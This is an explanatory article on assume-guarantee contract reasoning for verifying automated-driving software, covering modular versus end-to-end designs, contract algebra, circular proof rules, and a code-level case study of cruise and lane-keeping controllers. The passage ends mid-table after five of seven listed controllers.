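# Assume-guarantee reasoning for the safety of automated driving software, and its limits for neural networks

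## Driving software in modules and driving software trained end to end

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove a large system safe by proving smaller statements about its parts. For each part, engineers write down what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They check each part separately against its statement, then check that the statements fit together. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time. Researchers have since applied it to automated driving, in which software steers and brakes a vehicle using sensor data.

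Assume-guarantee reasoning works best when the parts of a system exchange quantities that a person can read, such as distances and speeds, as they still do in much driving software. But developers increasingly train the whole chain as one neural network, or as several joined networks, whose parts exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning.

### A stopped car, module by module

The traditional design is a driving stack, a chain of software modules that turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Each module has defined inputs and outputs, and the set of values that one module passes to another is an interface. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a vehicle is travelling along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a car has stopped in its lane 50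 metres ahead. This example uses invented numbers and the usual division of work between modules.

Sensing collects camera images, distances from laser pulses (lidar), distances and speeds from radar, and the vehicle's own speed. Perception turns these raw measurements, which don't yet identify any objects, into an object list. Here the only entry that matters is a car 50 m ahead, 0.1 m left of the lane's centre, 4.5 m long, with a speed of 0 m/s. Prediction adds a forecast of where each object will be over the next several seconds. The stopped car will probably stay where it is, but the forecast also includes some probability that it pulls away.

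Planning uses the forecasts and the route to compute a path, with a time and a speed at each point. Braking at a constant 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs six seconds and 45 m to stop, so the path ends 5 m behind the car. Control converts the path into brake and steering commands and corrects them when the vehicle drifts off the path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the same chain, with a further layer that locates the vehicle on a map.

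Everything from the object list onward has units. If the vehicle stops too late, an engineer can check the logs to see whether the list had the wrong distance or the planner had the right one and braked too gently. Kapse counts this traceability among the main advantages of the modular design. The design's weakness is that errors pass from one module to the next, so a misclassified traffic light can produce a wrong path and then a collision. The interfaces also discard information. Kapse notes that an object detector typically outputs a box and a class label and omits the context. If the stopped car has its hazard lights on and a door half open, the entry "car, 50 m, 0 m/s" includes neither fact.

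### The cost of testing the whole vehicle

Developers could ignore the modules and drive the finished vehicle until they trust it, but the large amount of driving they already do is expensive. Experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* expect a city robotaxi to need more than $3 billion of software investment before it is ready for the market. McKinsey suggests that the high cost of validation is one reason estimates for advanced automation have risen. In an informal November 2025 survey of more than 40 industry leaders, reported in McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI*, safety assurance ranked first among their main challenges, at 23%.

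A road test is also evidence about the version of the software that drove. Once the planner changes, the accumulated kilometres are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. Engineers can reply that the change was small and affected nothing else, but to support that claim they need to explain which parts of the software depend on which, and that explanation is already an argument about modules.

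A mathematical proof about the whole vehicle at once faces a different obstacle, the size of the system to be analysed. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) consider a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour channels. With 256 levels per channel, there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. They judge that even without the learned parts, a combined formal model of all the components would probably be too large to analyse.

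This is why developers want to argue for safety module by module. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) points out that with fixed interfaces, developers can secure each software service independently and later replace one without securing the entire system again, provided that the service performs according to its specification. The specification therefore has to state the right requirements in terms that someone can check.

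### Contracts

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a module's specification is a contract, written as a pair (A, G), which states that the module delivers the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, give the example of a fridge that preserves food provided that the plug supplies power without interruption. The maker of the fridge doesn't need to know how the power station works.

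For the stopped car, three teams might write these contracts:

- **Perception.** Assuming daylight and a dry road, the object list includes every stopped car before the vehicle comes within 50 m of it, and gives its distance to within 2 m.
- **Planning.** Assuming a speed of at most 15 m/s and a listed distance of at least 48 m, the path ends 5 m short of the listed position and never requires braking harder than 3 m/s².
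- **Control.** Assuming a dry road and a path that requires no more than 4 m/s² of braking, the vehicle stops within 1 m of the path's end.

The pieces fit. A true distance of 50 m can appear in the list as 48 m at worst, which is what planning assumes. Stopping from 15 m/s in the remaining 43 m takes about 2.6 m/s², which is within what control assumes. In the worst case the perception error uses up 2 m of the 5 m margin and the control error another 1 m, so at least 2 m of clear road remains. Nobody had to think about camera pixels and brake hydraulics together. If the perception team later swaps in a better detector that meets the same contract, the 2 m still stands. (A real stack recomputes its path many times a second, which makes the argument longer but does not change its shape.)

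Discharging an assumption means showing that another module, or the environment, satisfies it. No module can discharge the assumption "daylight and a dry road", which belongs to the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which developers design a driving system. An operator discharges it by keeping the vehicle inside the domain. For instance, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Austin in March 2025 within a mapped boundary and widened the area as data on local performance came in.

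Filippidis and Murray trace the idea to Tony Hoare's logic, which built on work by Robert Floyd and described a program by a precondition, which holds before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds when it finishes. This was not enough for a system like a car, because its software never finishes and its modules run at the same time, so one can change data while another is using it.

Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, addressed parallel processes that change shared variables. Jones's technique gives each process a rely condition on the steps that other processes may take and a guarantee condition on its own steps, so an engineer can reason about the process in isolation. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) sets out and extends this technique. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a similar approach in 1981 for processes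 that exchange messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) showed how to combine the specifications of the components into a specification of the network.

In 1985, Amir Pnueli restated pairs of assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what is always or eventually true. Around the same time, Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday programming as "design by contract". *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2000) states the principle common to both, that "a module will behave properly only if its environment does".

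Writing down such pairs of assumptions and guarantees is not yet a proof. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the standard warning that if two processes each wait for the other to move first, both meet their contracts but neither ever moves. The formal rules are meant to exclude such cases.

### Neural networks and end-to-end training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples rather than set by hand. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. To train the network, developers feed in an example and use a loss function to measure how far the output is from the desired one. They then compute the gradient, which shows how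 a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this over a very large number of examples.

By Kapse's account, ALVINN, a small road-following system from 1989, took 1,217 numbers as input: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one feedback value. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 46 output units that indicated how sharply to turn. Whatever ALVINN used about the road ahead therefore had to pass through 29 numbers. No one assigned these numbers meanings in advance, such as the position of the road's left edge. Training determined what they carried, and the only test was whether the output was correct. A latent representation is a vector of numbers, like these 29, that is passed inside a trained network and whose entries have no meaning fixed in advance.

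Driving software can use neural networks and still have readable interfaces. The perception module of a traditional stack often contains a neural network, which developers train on images labeled with the positions of cars, so it outputs positions. In end-to-end training, the error signal comes from the final driving output instead. Developers connect the parts, compare that output with a good one (what a competent human driver did, for example) and propagate the gradient back through all the layers to the raw input. They do this, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, because the network can then learn intermediate representations that suit the whole driving task instead of one subtask. The hazard lights and the half-open door can now influence the path if they help the network match good driving.

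In the example of the stopped car 50 m ahead, the early layers of a jointly trained network might convert the camera images into a grid that covers the road as if seen from above, with a vector of 256 numbers in each cell. Later layers combine the vectors that are relevant to driving. The last layers produce a path, again expressed in metres and seconds, along which the automated car slows down from 15 m/s and stops 5 m short of the stopped car.

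The vectors in between must encode the car's distance in some form, or the path would not end where it does, but no single entry has to equal 50. The distance may be spread over hundreds of entries and mixed with the car's colour and the wetness of the road. If developers retrain the network, it can produce quite different vectors for the same scene and still output the same path.

### Three designs, and who uses them

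Driving software today falls roughly into three designs. In a stack of separately built modules, each team writes or trains its own part, and the modules pass each other quantities that people can read. In a single network, such as ALVINN or Nvidia's later DAVE-2, one model runs from sensors to path or steering and has no designed internal interfaces. A jointly trained modular network lies between the two, with recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning that are trained together. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts as optimised "under a shared objective" and gives the research systems MP3, UniAD and DiffStack as examples.

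A jointly trained modular network can be less readable than its division into modules suggests. McKinsey's article on generative AI says the intermediate outputs of such systems are visible and can be validated independently. That description fits DiffStack, whose modules pass each other predicted trajectories, but it fits UniAD less well. Ullrich and colleagues sorted published systems by what crosses their internal interfaces. None of the five they class as modular end-to-end planners, including UniAD, relies on plain readable quantities. The five use queries (vectors with which one part draws information out of another), tokens (small packets of encoded information) or both. Such a network can display a readable list of objects while its planner works from the underlying vectors.

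Recent sources disagree on how common each design is, partly because they count different things. Ullrich and colleagues, writing in January 2026, find classical modular stacks "still dominantly deployed", with jointly trained modular designs emerging at Tesla and the British company Wayve. Two months later, Nebot and Berrio Perez described end-to-end learning as "becoming a dominant commercial strategy", with several manufacturers planning supervised systems from 2026. The two sources also classify Tesla's software differently, which matters for a safety argument. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as a single neural network since version 12, released in 2024, whereas Ullrich and colleagues place it among the modular designs.

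Most industry experts in the McKinsey survey behind *Where to next?* expected hybrid systems, such as an end-to-end model with conventional software that checks its planned path. Only 22% expected purely end-to-end systems to become the dominant approach, and fewer than 10% expected this for uses above Level 3, the level at which a driver may stop watching the road under set conditions. These answers are already old. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* dates the survey to January 2025 and puts the number of respondents at 91.

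In China, the supplier Momenta put an end-to-end model refined by reinforcement learning (training by reward) into production cars in the third quarter of 2025 (Huanqiu, 2026). Cao (2026), in *Chances slim for new NOA players*, reports that 3.13 million cars with urban driving assistance were sold in China from January to November 2025, or 15.1% of registrations, though that figure covers all designs, not just end-to-end ones. Nvidia has since built the mixture the experts described, in which a classical stack and a learned one each generate a path and an arbiter selects between them in real time, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

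The readable stack is still in use, but a safety method that covers only that stack would miss a good part of what manufacturers now sell or plan to sell. Ullrich and colleagues already see the practice of securing modules one by one reaching its limits as the modules grow more dependent on each other. The first contract above, "The listed distance is within 2 m of the true one", refers to a number that the perception module passes on. If the module passes on 256-entry vectors instead of an object list, there is no listed distance for the contract to refer to. This leaves open what engineers can still promise at an interface that no one can read.

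## How guarantees pass from one module to the next

The three contracts for the stopped car fitted together because each assumption matched a guarantee from another module or the operator. A reader could check this by eye, but that becomes unreliable with dozens of modules, or with modules that depend on each other in a loop. Engineers then need rules for when a set of local checks proves something about the whole vehicle. Many of these rules come from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement.

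### The triple and the basic rule

Take a module M, a property P that the system should have, and an assumption A about the system in which M will run. The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write this as

for every E: if E || M ⊨ A, then E || M ⊨ P

where E is whatever surrounds M, the sign || joins modules that run side by side, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Because the definition covers every E, M's developers can check the triple without knowing which surroundings M will get. The triple ⟨true, M, P⟩ has an assumption that always holds, so M delivers P anywhere.

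The simplest rule for two modules is:

from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ || M₂, P⟩

If every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, and every system that contains M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The combined system contains M₂, so it satisfies A. It also contains M₁, so by the first premise it satisfies P.

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small communication channel. One module takes in an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement before taking the next. The other receives the item, outputs it and then acknowledges it. Inputs and outputs must alternate, starting with an input. The first module can't ensure this alone, because it doesn't control the outputs, but it can under the assumption that no output comes before a send and no acknowledgement comes between a send and its output. The second module satisfies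 that assumption by itself, which completes the proof. To check each triple, a model checker adds an error state to which every violation leads, and searches for a way to reach it.

The rule works with any A that makes both triples true, but whether it saves effort depends on A. When the system is safe, M₂ itself can always serve as A, but the first check then covers the whole system again. A useful assumption omits most of M₂'s behavior and keeps just enough for M₁ to satisfy P. Engineers find such assumptions hard to write by hand, but programs can now compute some of them.

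In a longer chain, the assumption about one module's surroundings becomes the property that the remaining modules must guarantee: ⟨A₁, M₁, P⟩, then ⟨A₂, M₂, A₁⟩, and so on until a module needs no assumption. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead divide an autonomous vehicle into two modules. M₁ contains the controller and the vehicle's physical motion, M₂ contains the camera and the perception network, and the assumption A becomes a requirement on the network's estimates.

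### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A triple is about a particular module, but designers often want to combine specifications before any module exists. For this they use an algebra of contracts. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a thesis chapter adapted from papers by Graebener, Badithela, Incer and Murray, starts from behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the relevant values, such as the true gap, the estimated gap, the speed and the brake command at every moment of a drive. A module is the set of behaviours it permits. The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of behaviours, and ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A.

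A module M implements the contract (A, G) if

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

In words, every behaviour that M permits either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. If the assumption fails, M can behave in any way without violating the contract.

The contracts (A, G) and (A, G ∪ ¬A) therefore have the same implementations. Putting a contract into the second form is called saturation. For example, if a contract assumes daylight and guarantees that "the estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap", saturation changes the guarantee to "the estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap, or it is not daylight". The formulas for combining contracts give wrong answers if the contracts are not saturated first.

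For saturated contracts, C₁ refines C₂ if

A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

So C₁ covers every environment that C₂ covers and permits no behavior that C₂ forbids, and any module that implements C₁ can replace one that implements C₂. For example, a detector accurate to 1 m by day and night can replace one accurate to 2 m by day. A new detector accurate to 1 m by day, but only on dry roads, may well be better on average than the 2 m detector. But its contract doesn't refine the 2 m detector's contract, which also covers wet roads, so the safety proof doesn't carry over.

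Two saturated contracts combine into a contract (A, G) for the pair of modules:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂

The pair provides both modules' guarantees. Its assumption, A, starts from A₁ ∩ A₂, which covers everything that either module needs. But the modules meet some of these needs for each other, and the surroundings shouldn't have to meet them again. Correct modules never produce a behaviour in ¬G₁ or ¬G₂, so the surroundings don't have to rule such behaviours out. The algebra discharges assumptions by adding these two sets to A, which makes A less demanding.

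The same chapter defines an inverse operation, the quotient. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the part already built, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part. A team with a finished planner and brakes could use it to work out what perception has to deliver.

### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes respond 0.5 s after a command and then slow the car at 6 m/s². Perception estimates the gap to the obstacle with an error of at most 2 m.

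During the reaction time the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/2b, here 400/12 = 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop. Since the estimated gap may be 2 m too long, planning has to command full braking when the estimate falls to 45.3 m. In the worst permitted case the true gap is then 43.3 m, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A real design would add a margin.

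If perception overestimates the gap by 5 m, planning issues the command at an estimated 45.3 m, when the true gap is 40.3 m. The car travels 10 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 30.3 m. Its speed at the obstacle is the square root of 400 − 2 × 6 × 30.3, or about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees | In the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight | Estimated gap within 2 m of the true gap | Broken: the error was 5 m in daylight |
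| Planning | Speed at most 20 m/s | Full-braking command once the estimated gap is 45.3 m | Held |
| Control | Dry road | At least 6 m/s² of braking, from 0.5 s after the command | Held until impact |

Planning and control did exactly what their contracts require, and the car still crashed. The proof needed all three guarantees, and one was false.

The composition formula gives the same answer. Here planning and control count as one braking part, whose contract is that the car stops in time if the error is at most 2 m. The speed limit and the dry road are taken as given. Perception's assumption A₁ is daylight, and the braking part's assumption A₂ is an error of at most 2 m. The set A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the daylight behaviours with a small error, and ¬G₁ contains those with a large error. Together they make up all daylight behaviours, so the condition on the error drops out. The last set, ¬G₂,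 adds only behaviours in which the error is small and the car fails to stop, which a correct braking part never produces. In effect, the combined system assumes only daylight. In the collision, daylight held and the car didn't stop, so at least one module must have broken its contract.

If perception overestimates the gap by x metres more than the promised 2 m, the impact speed is √(2bx), as long as the car has begun to brake. Even one extra metre gives 3.5 m/s. Underestimates don't undermine this proof, because they make the car brake early. The safety argument therefore needs only the part of perception's guarantee that limits overestimates. However, a detector that always reports a gap of zero would also satisfy that part, and a car using it would never set off.

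The rule is sound, but it can combine only the assumptions that someone has written down. The arithmetic also assumes that planning compares the gap with the threshold continuously, which no contract in the table states. If planning compares them 20 times a second, the car moves 1 m between comparisons, and the threshold has to rise to 46.3 m.

### When two modules assume things of each other

In the braking example, information flows in one direction, but prediction and planning form a loop. What the automated car should do depends on what the driver behind will do, which in turn depends on what the automated car does.

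Suppose that prediction gives correct forecasts of the following car as long as the automated car's plans are gentle, meaning that they never require braking harder than 3 m/s². Suppose also that planning produces gentle plans as long as the forecasts are correct, since it then never has to make an emergency stop. The basic rule can't get started, because neither module works without an assumption. A tempting shortcut is to let the two assumptions discharge each other:

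from ⟨G₂, M₁, G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁, M₂, G₂⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ || M₂, G₁ and G₂⟩

This rule is unsound as stated. If the forecasts are wrong and the plans are harsh, each module's assumption is false, so both triples can be true even though both guarantees fail. The summary of *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) calls reasoning with such rules "delicate", because some of them are circular in form.

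Time provides the way out. Let the software run in numbered cycles, starting from 0, and restate the two contracts:

- Prediction: if the plans in all cycles before n were gentle, the forecast in cycle n is correct.
- Planning: if the forecasts in all cycles before n were correct, the plan in cycle n is gentle.

Both guarantees hold in cycle 0 without any assumption, because no cycle comes before it. If both have held up to some cycle, the contracts ensure that they hold in the next one, so they hold in every cycle. Now suppose that something does go wrong, and that the first failure is an incorrect forecast. All earlier plans were gentle, so prediction's assumption held, and the incorrect forecast breaks prediction's own contract. If both modules first fail in the same cycle, both have broken their contracts.

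Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, build this idea into the contract by requiring the system's guarantee M to remain true at least one step longer than the environment's assumption E. The extra step lets the induction move forward. They point out that the more obvious specification, "if the environment satisfies E, the system satisfies M", is weaker because it allows the system to violate M first, provided the environment violates E later.

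The argument also depends on the order of events within a cycle. Planning would normally use the current forecast rather than the previous one. This works if prediction uses the previous plan, because the forecast for cycle n is then made before the plan for cycle n. If each module's contract depends on the other's output in the same cycle, both can fail at once without either breaking its contract, and the argument no longer holds.

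Induction over time works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation of such a property happens at a definite moment, so there is always a first one. A property with "eventually" in it has no such moment, so the deadlock in Rushby's warning can slip past the rule. Consider a narrow street with an oncoming van, and two very simple modules:

- Planning outputs "wait" until it has received the forecast "the van yields", and "go" from then on.
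- Prediction outputs "the van keeps coming" until it has received the plan "go", and "the van yields" from then on.

Planning satisfies the contract "if the forecast 'the van yields' eventually comes, 'go' eventually comes". Prediction satisfies the reverse contract, "if 'go' eventually comes, the forecast 'the van yields' eventually comes". Planning outputs "wait" and prediction outputs "the van keeps coming" in every cycle, forever. Both contracts hold because neither assumption ever comes true, yet by the circular rule the car would eventually go. The first-violation argument doesn't help because there is no cycle in which either guarantee has definitely failed. Even after a million cycles, the promised output might still come in the next one.

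Adding a deadline fixes this. "The car goes by cycle 100" is a safety property, because by cycle 100 the car has either gone or not. In Abadi and Lamport's form, planning's guarantee must now hold for one step longer than its assumption. In the deadlock, the assumption "the van yields by cycle 100" and the guarantee "the car goes by cycle 100" both fail in cycle 100, so the planning module fails its own check and engineers find the deadlock during analysis. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a deadline in their 2018 example of an emergency braking system, which must bring the speed to zero within three seconds of a red light.

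Engineers can also break the loop. The 2008 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues includes a rule in which one module appears twice. For two modules it reads:

from ⟨A₁, M₁, P⟩, ⟨A₂, M₂, A₁⟩ and ⟨true, M₁, A₂⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ || M₂, P⟩

In the motorway case, M₁ is planning and M₂ is prediction. Planning first guarantees gentle plans regardless of the forecasts, for instance through a fixed limit of 3 m/s² in the code. Prediction then guarantees correct forecasts, which planning uses to guarantee that no collision occurs. The proof needs no induction over cycles because the last triple has no assumption. However, this planner can never brake hard, even for a child in the road. If the designers add an emergency brake, using it breaks prediction's assumption, and they need a separate argument for what happens next.

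Circular rules can also make proofs less work. *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* compares an automated circular method with an established non-circular one, and reports that the circular method can produce much smaller assumptions and therefore shorter checks.

### Whether splitting the proof saves work

A system of ten modules with 100 states each can have up to 100¹⁰ states. Researchers call this problem state explosion, and splitting the system seems like the obvious solution.

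*Breaking up is hard to do* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) tested whether assume-guarantee reasoning could verify systems too large to check whole. They took a set of concurrent systems with properties to verify, and tried every way to divide each system's modules into two groups. (Ten modules allow 511 such divisions.) A program generated the assumptions, so the result didn't depend on an engineer's skill. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated parts. Assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems than a whole-system check in only a few cases, and those systems were only "a few sizes larger". They called the results discouraging. The summary of the 2006 version, which Avrunin reprints in *Publications of George Avrunin*, says that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning".

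A 2008 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, is more favourable about the same line of work. It reports that, for most of the four properties studied in a model petrol station and the nine in a user-interface system called Chiron, the split proof performed better than the whole-system check and needed only a one-state assumption. The two accounts partly measure different things, since a method can perform better at a given system size and still run out of memory soon after the other method does.

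For their own experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately picked some of the harder properties and improved the method. The new version starts with only a few of the actions at an interface and adds others when the proof needs them. Even so, in their comparison of 16 cases, the whole-system check was faster in 15. For one Chiron property, the split proof hadn't finished after 30 minutes on a system that the whole-system check handled in under two seconds. The exception came from flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources:

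| Users | Split proof | Whole-system check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 91.8 s | Out of memory |

Each added user roughly tripled the time for the split proof, while going from four users to five multiplied the time for the whole-system check by 19. The split proof therefore saves time only once the system is big enough. For most of the systems in these studies, that size was larger than any tested, if it existed at all.

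The size of the interface had a large effect on the proof. In a two-group version of the rover model with three users, the method first built its assumption from every action that crossed the interface, but the assumption grew to 377 states and the proof didn't finish. With only the actions the proof needed, the assumption had 8 states and the proof took 12 seconds. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, had reached a similar view from their own case studies. They found no "instant solutions", and success depended on constructing suitable simplified versions of the modules.

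Later work has concentrated on where to divide a system. Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024), in *Recomposition*, studied a protocol by which several databases agree to commit a transaction or abort it. With nine databases, an established model checker verified the whole protocol in nearly ten minutes. With ten, it hadn't finished after an hour and 48 million states. After the researchers divided the protocol into four parts, the check took 1 minute 32 seconds and never held more than 261,002 states. Their method combines the parts step by step and simplifies the intermediate results, so nobody has to supply assumptions. They warn that dividing a protocol can also slow the check, so their tool regroups the parts in several promising ways and runs these in parallel.

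Contract tools don't need to search for assumptions because engineers write them. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) presents AGREE, which attaches a contract to each module in a model of the system's architecture and uses a model checker based on induction. In one small example, module A guarantees an output below twice its input, and module B guarantees an output below its input plus 15, both for inputs below 20. Module C adds their outputs. The system's output must stay below 50 for any input below 10. If A and B both read the system's input, A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25, so the sum is below 45 and the requirement holds. If B reads A's output instead, B's output can approach 35 and the sum can approach 55, so the same contracts no longer prove the requirement. The tool only has to check a few inequalities and how the modules are connected,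 however complicated the modules are inside.

Pacti, a more recent tool, takes contracts written as linear inequalities and computes the contract for a combination of modules, or the quotient, which describes what a missing module must deliver. This is useful early in design, before any code exists, when engineers want to know how much perception error the brakes can tolerate. Pacti doesn't overturn Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke's result, which concerns how much computation it takes to generate assumptions and check modules against them. It leaves the checking to other methods.

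For driving software, it often doesn't matter whether splitting the system is faster than checking it whole, because no one can build a complete model of the vehicle. Splitting it at least lets engineers prove something about the conventional modules. In the vehicle that Păsăreanu and colleagues divided in 2023, standard model checking could handle the controller and the vehicle's motion. They judged it infeasible to formally prove the other triple, that the camera and network together satisfy the assumption, because the network is too complex and no one knows how to model the camera and the changing conditions around it precisely enough.

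## A full example: keeping distance and keeping the lane

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proof about controllers and vehicle motion can extend down to the program code. Its framework, CoCoSaFe, checks two controllers separately. Adaptive cruise control sets the acceleration so that the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping sets the curvature of the car's path so that it stays in its lane. Both run at the same time in the same car, so the contract is between parallel components rather than successive ones.

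### The vehicle and the contract

The model describes the car with five quantities: its speed v, the speed v₁ of the vehicle ahead, the gap h between them, the car's distance d from the centre of the lane, and its heading θ. They change as follows, where a dot means "rate of change of":

v̇ = a, v̇₁ = a₁, ḣ = v₁ − v

ḋ = v(θ − φ), θ̇ = vκ

The cruise controller chooses the acceleration a, and the lane keeper chooses the curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the path. The other driver determines a₁, and φ is the direction of the road. The car's speed appears in both equations on the second line, so lane keeping depends on the cruise controller. The equations on the first line don't depend on those on the second.

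The operational design domain sets these limits. The gap must be between 5 m and 200 m, and at least 0.8 s at the current speed. The car must stay within 2 m of the lane's centre. Speeds range from 1 to 130 km/h. The car can brake at up to 4 m/s², and the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 2 m/s².

Each controller assumes something that the other has to provide:

- **Cruise control** assumes that the curvature stays within 0.15 per metre in either direction. It guarantees the speed range, the gap and a speed low enough for the current bend.
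- **Lane keeping** assumes that the speed stays between 1 and 130 km/h. It guarantees the curvature range and the position in the lane.

"Low enough for the current bend" is the condition that couples the two. A car on a path of curvature κ needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and the tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². So the car holds the bend only if

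v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

with κ taken as positive for bends in either direction. The case study uses μ = 0.8. A slightly more slippery road, with μ = 0.7, lowers every limit by about 6%:

| Curvature (per metre) | Radius | Limit at μ = 0.7 | Limit at μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 167 m | 33.8 m/s (122 km/h) | 36.2 m/s (130 km/h) |
| 0.06 | 16.7 m | 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) | 11.4 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 0.15 | 6.7 m | 6.8 m/s (24 km/h) | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |

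### Safe sets

A car can be within all its limits when no controller can prevent a collision. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s and a vehicle 30 m ahead is moving at 1 km/h. At its current speed, the car would take a full second to cover the gap, so no limit is broken yet. But braking at 4 m/s², it would close about 110 m on the other vehicle before matching its speed, and the gap is only 30 m.

CoCoSaFe therefore works with invariant sets, which leave such states out. An invariant set is a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the vehicle for ever, however the other vehicle and the road behave within their stated limits. To find the largest one, an algorithm starts with every state inside the limits and removes those from which no permitted command is guaranteed to keep the vehicle in the set. Some of the remaining states can then fail the same test because the set is smaller,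 so the algorithm repeats the test until there are no more states to remove.

The method used here needs a linear model, but the full model isn't linear because speed multiplies both heading and curvature. The lane-keeping part is linear at a fixed speed, so Nenchev and colleagues divide the speed range into segments and compute 13 safe sets for it. For cruise control, they divide the curvature range and compute 10 sets. The sets shrink as speed or curvature rises, so a set computed for the upper end of a segment is valid throughout it.

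This approach is cautious. If ten equal segments cover curvatures from 0 to 0.15, the gentlest segment runs up to 0.015, and at μ = 0.7 its set caps the speed at 21 m/s (77 km/h) even on a straight road. Narrower segments raise the cap but require more sets. Each set is a list of linear inequalities, from 8 for lane keeping at top speed to 546 for cruise control in the sharpest bend. Computing a set took between 12 seconds and six minutes, and the same sets work for every controller.

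### Checking the code one step ahead

Once a safe set exists, the checker only has to examine one step, here 0.2 s, rather than a whole drive. If the controller's command leads from every state in the set to a state in the set, a car that starts inside is still inside after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Methods that follow the software over many steps generally have run times that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

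The check uses a bounded model checker, a program that explores every execution of a piece of code up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. It covers every state in the safe set, combined with all permitted values for the other driver and the road. For each combination, it runs the controller's actual C++ code, computes the next state from the model and tests whether that state is still in the set. If a combination leads out of the set, the checker returns it as a counterexample. It also finds ordinary programming errors, such as numbers too large for their variables.

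This fails for neural networks. The cruise controller in the study has a single middle layer of 30 units, each of which is either on or off for a given input, so there can be up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion. The checker ran into its one-hour time limit. Nenchev and colleagues therefore split the task into three steps:

1. The bounded model checker runs the complete controller, with the real network, on a few selected states.
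2. It then checks the surrounding code, which loads and runs the network, with a tiny network of three middle units in place of the real one.
3. Marabou, a program built for verifying neural networks, checks whether the real network keeps the car in the set from every state in it.

Only the third step is about safe driving in general. The first two check the code around the network for faults, and they could miss a fault that appears only when the full-sized network is combined with a state nobody selected.

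### Seven controllers

The study used an ordinary workstation to check seven controller types from the literature, with the driver's desired speed fixed at 130 km/h and the desired gap at 1.8 s.

| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: switching proportional | 10 | Failed | 3.0 min |
| Cruise: non-linear | 15 | Failed | 5.1 min |
| Cruise: model-predictive | 5,521 | Passed | 6.1 min |
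| Cruise: neural network | 1,672 | Failed | 21.4 min |
| Lane: proportional-integral | 8 | Failed | 2.5 min |
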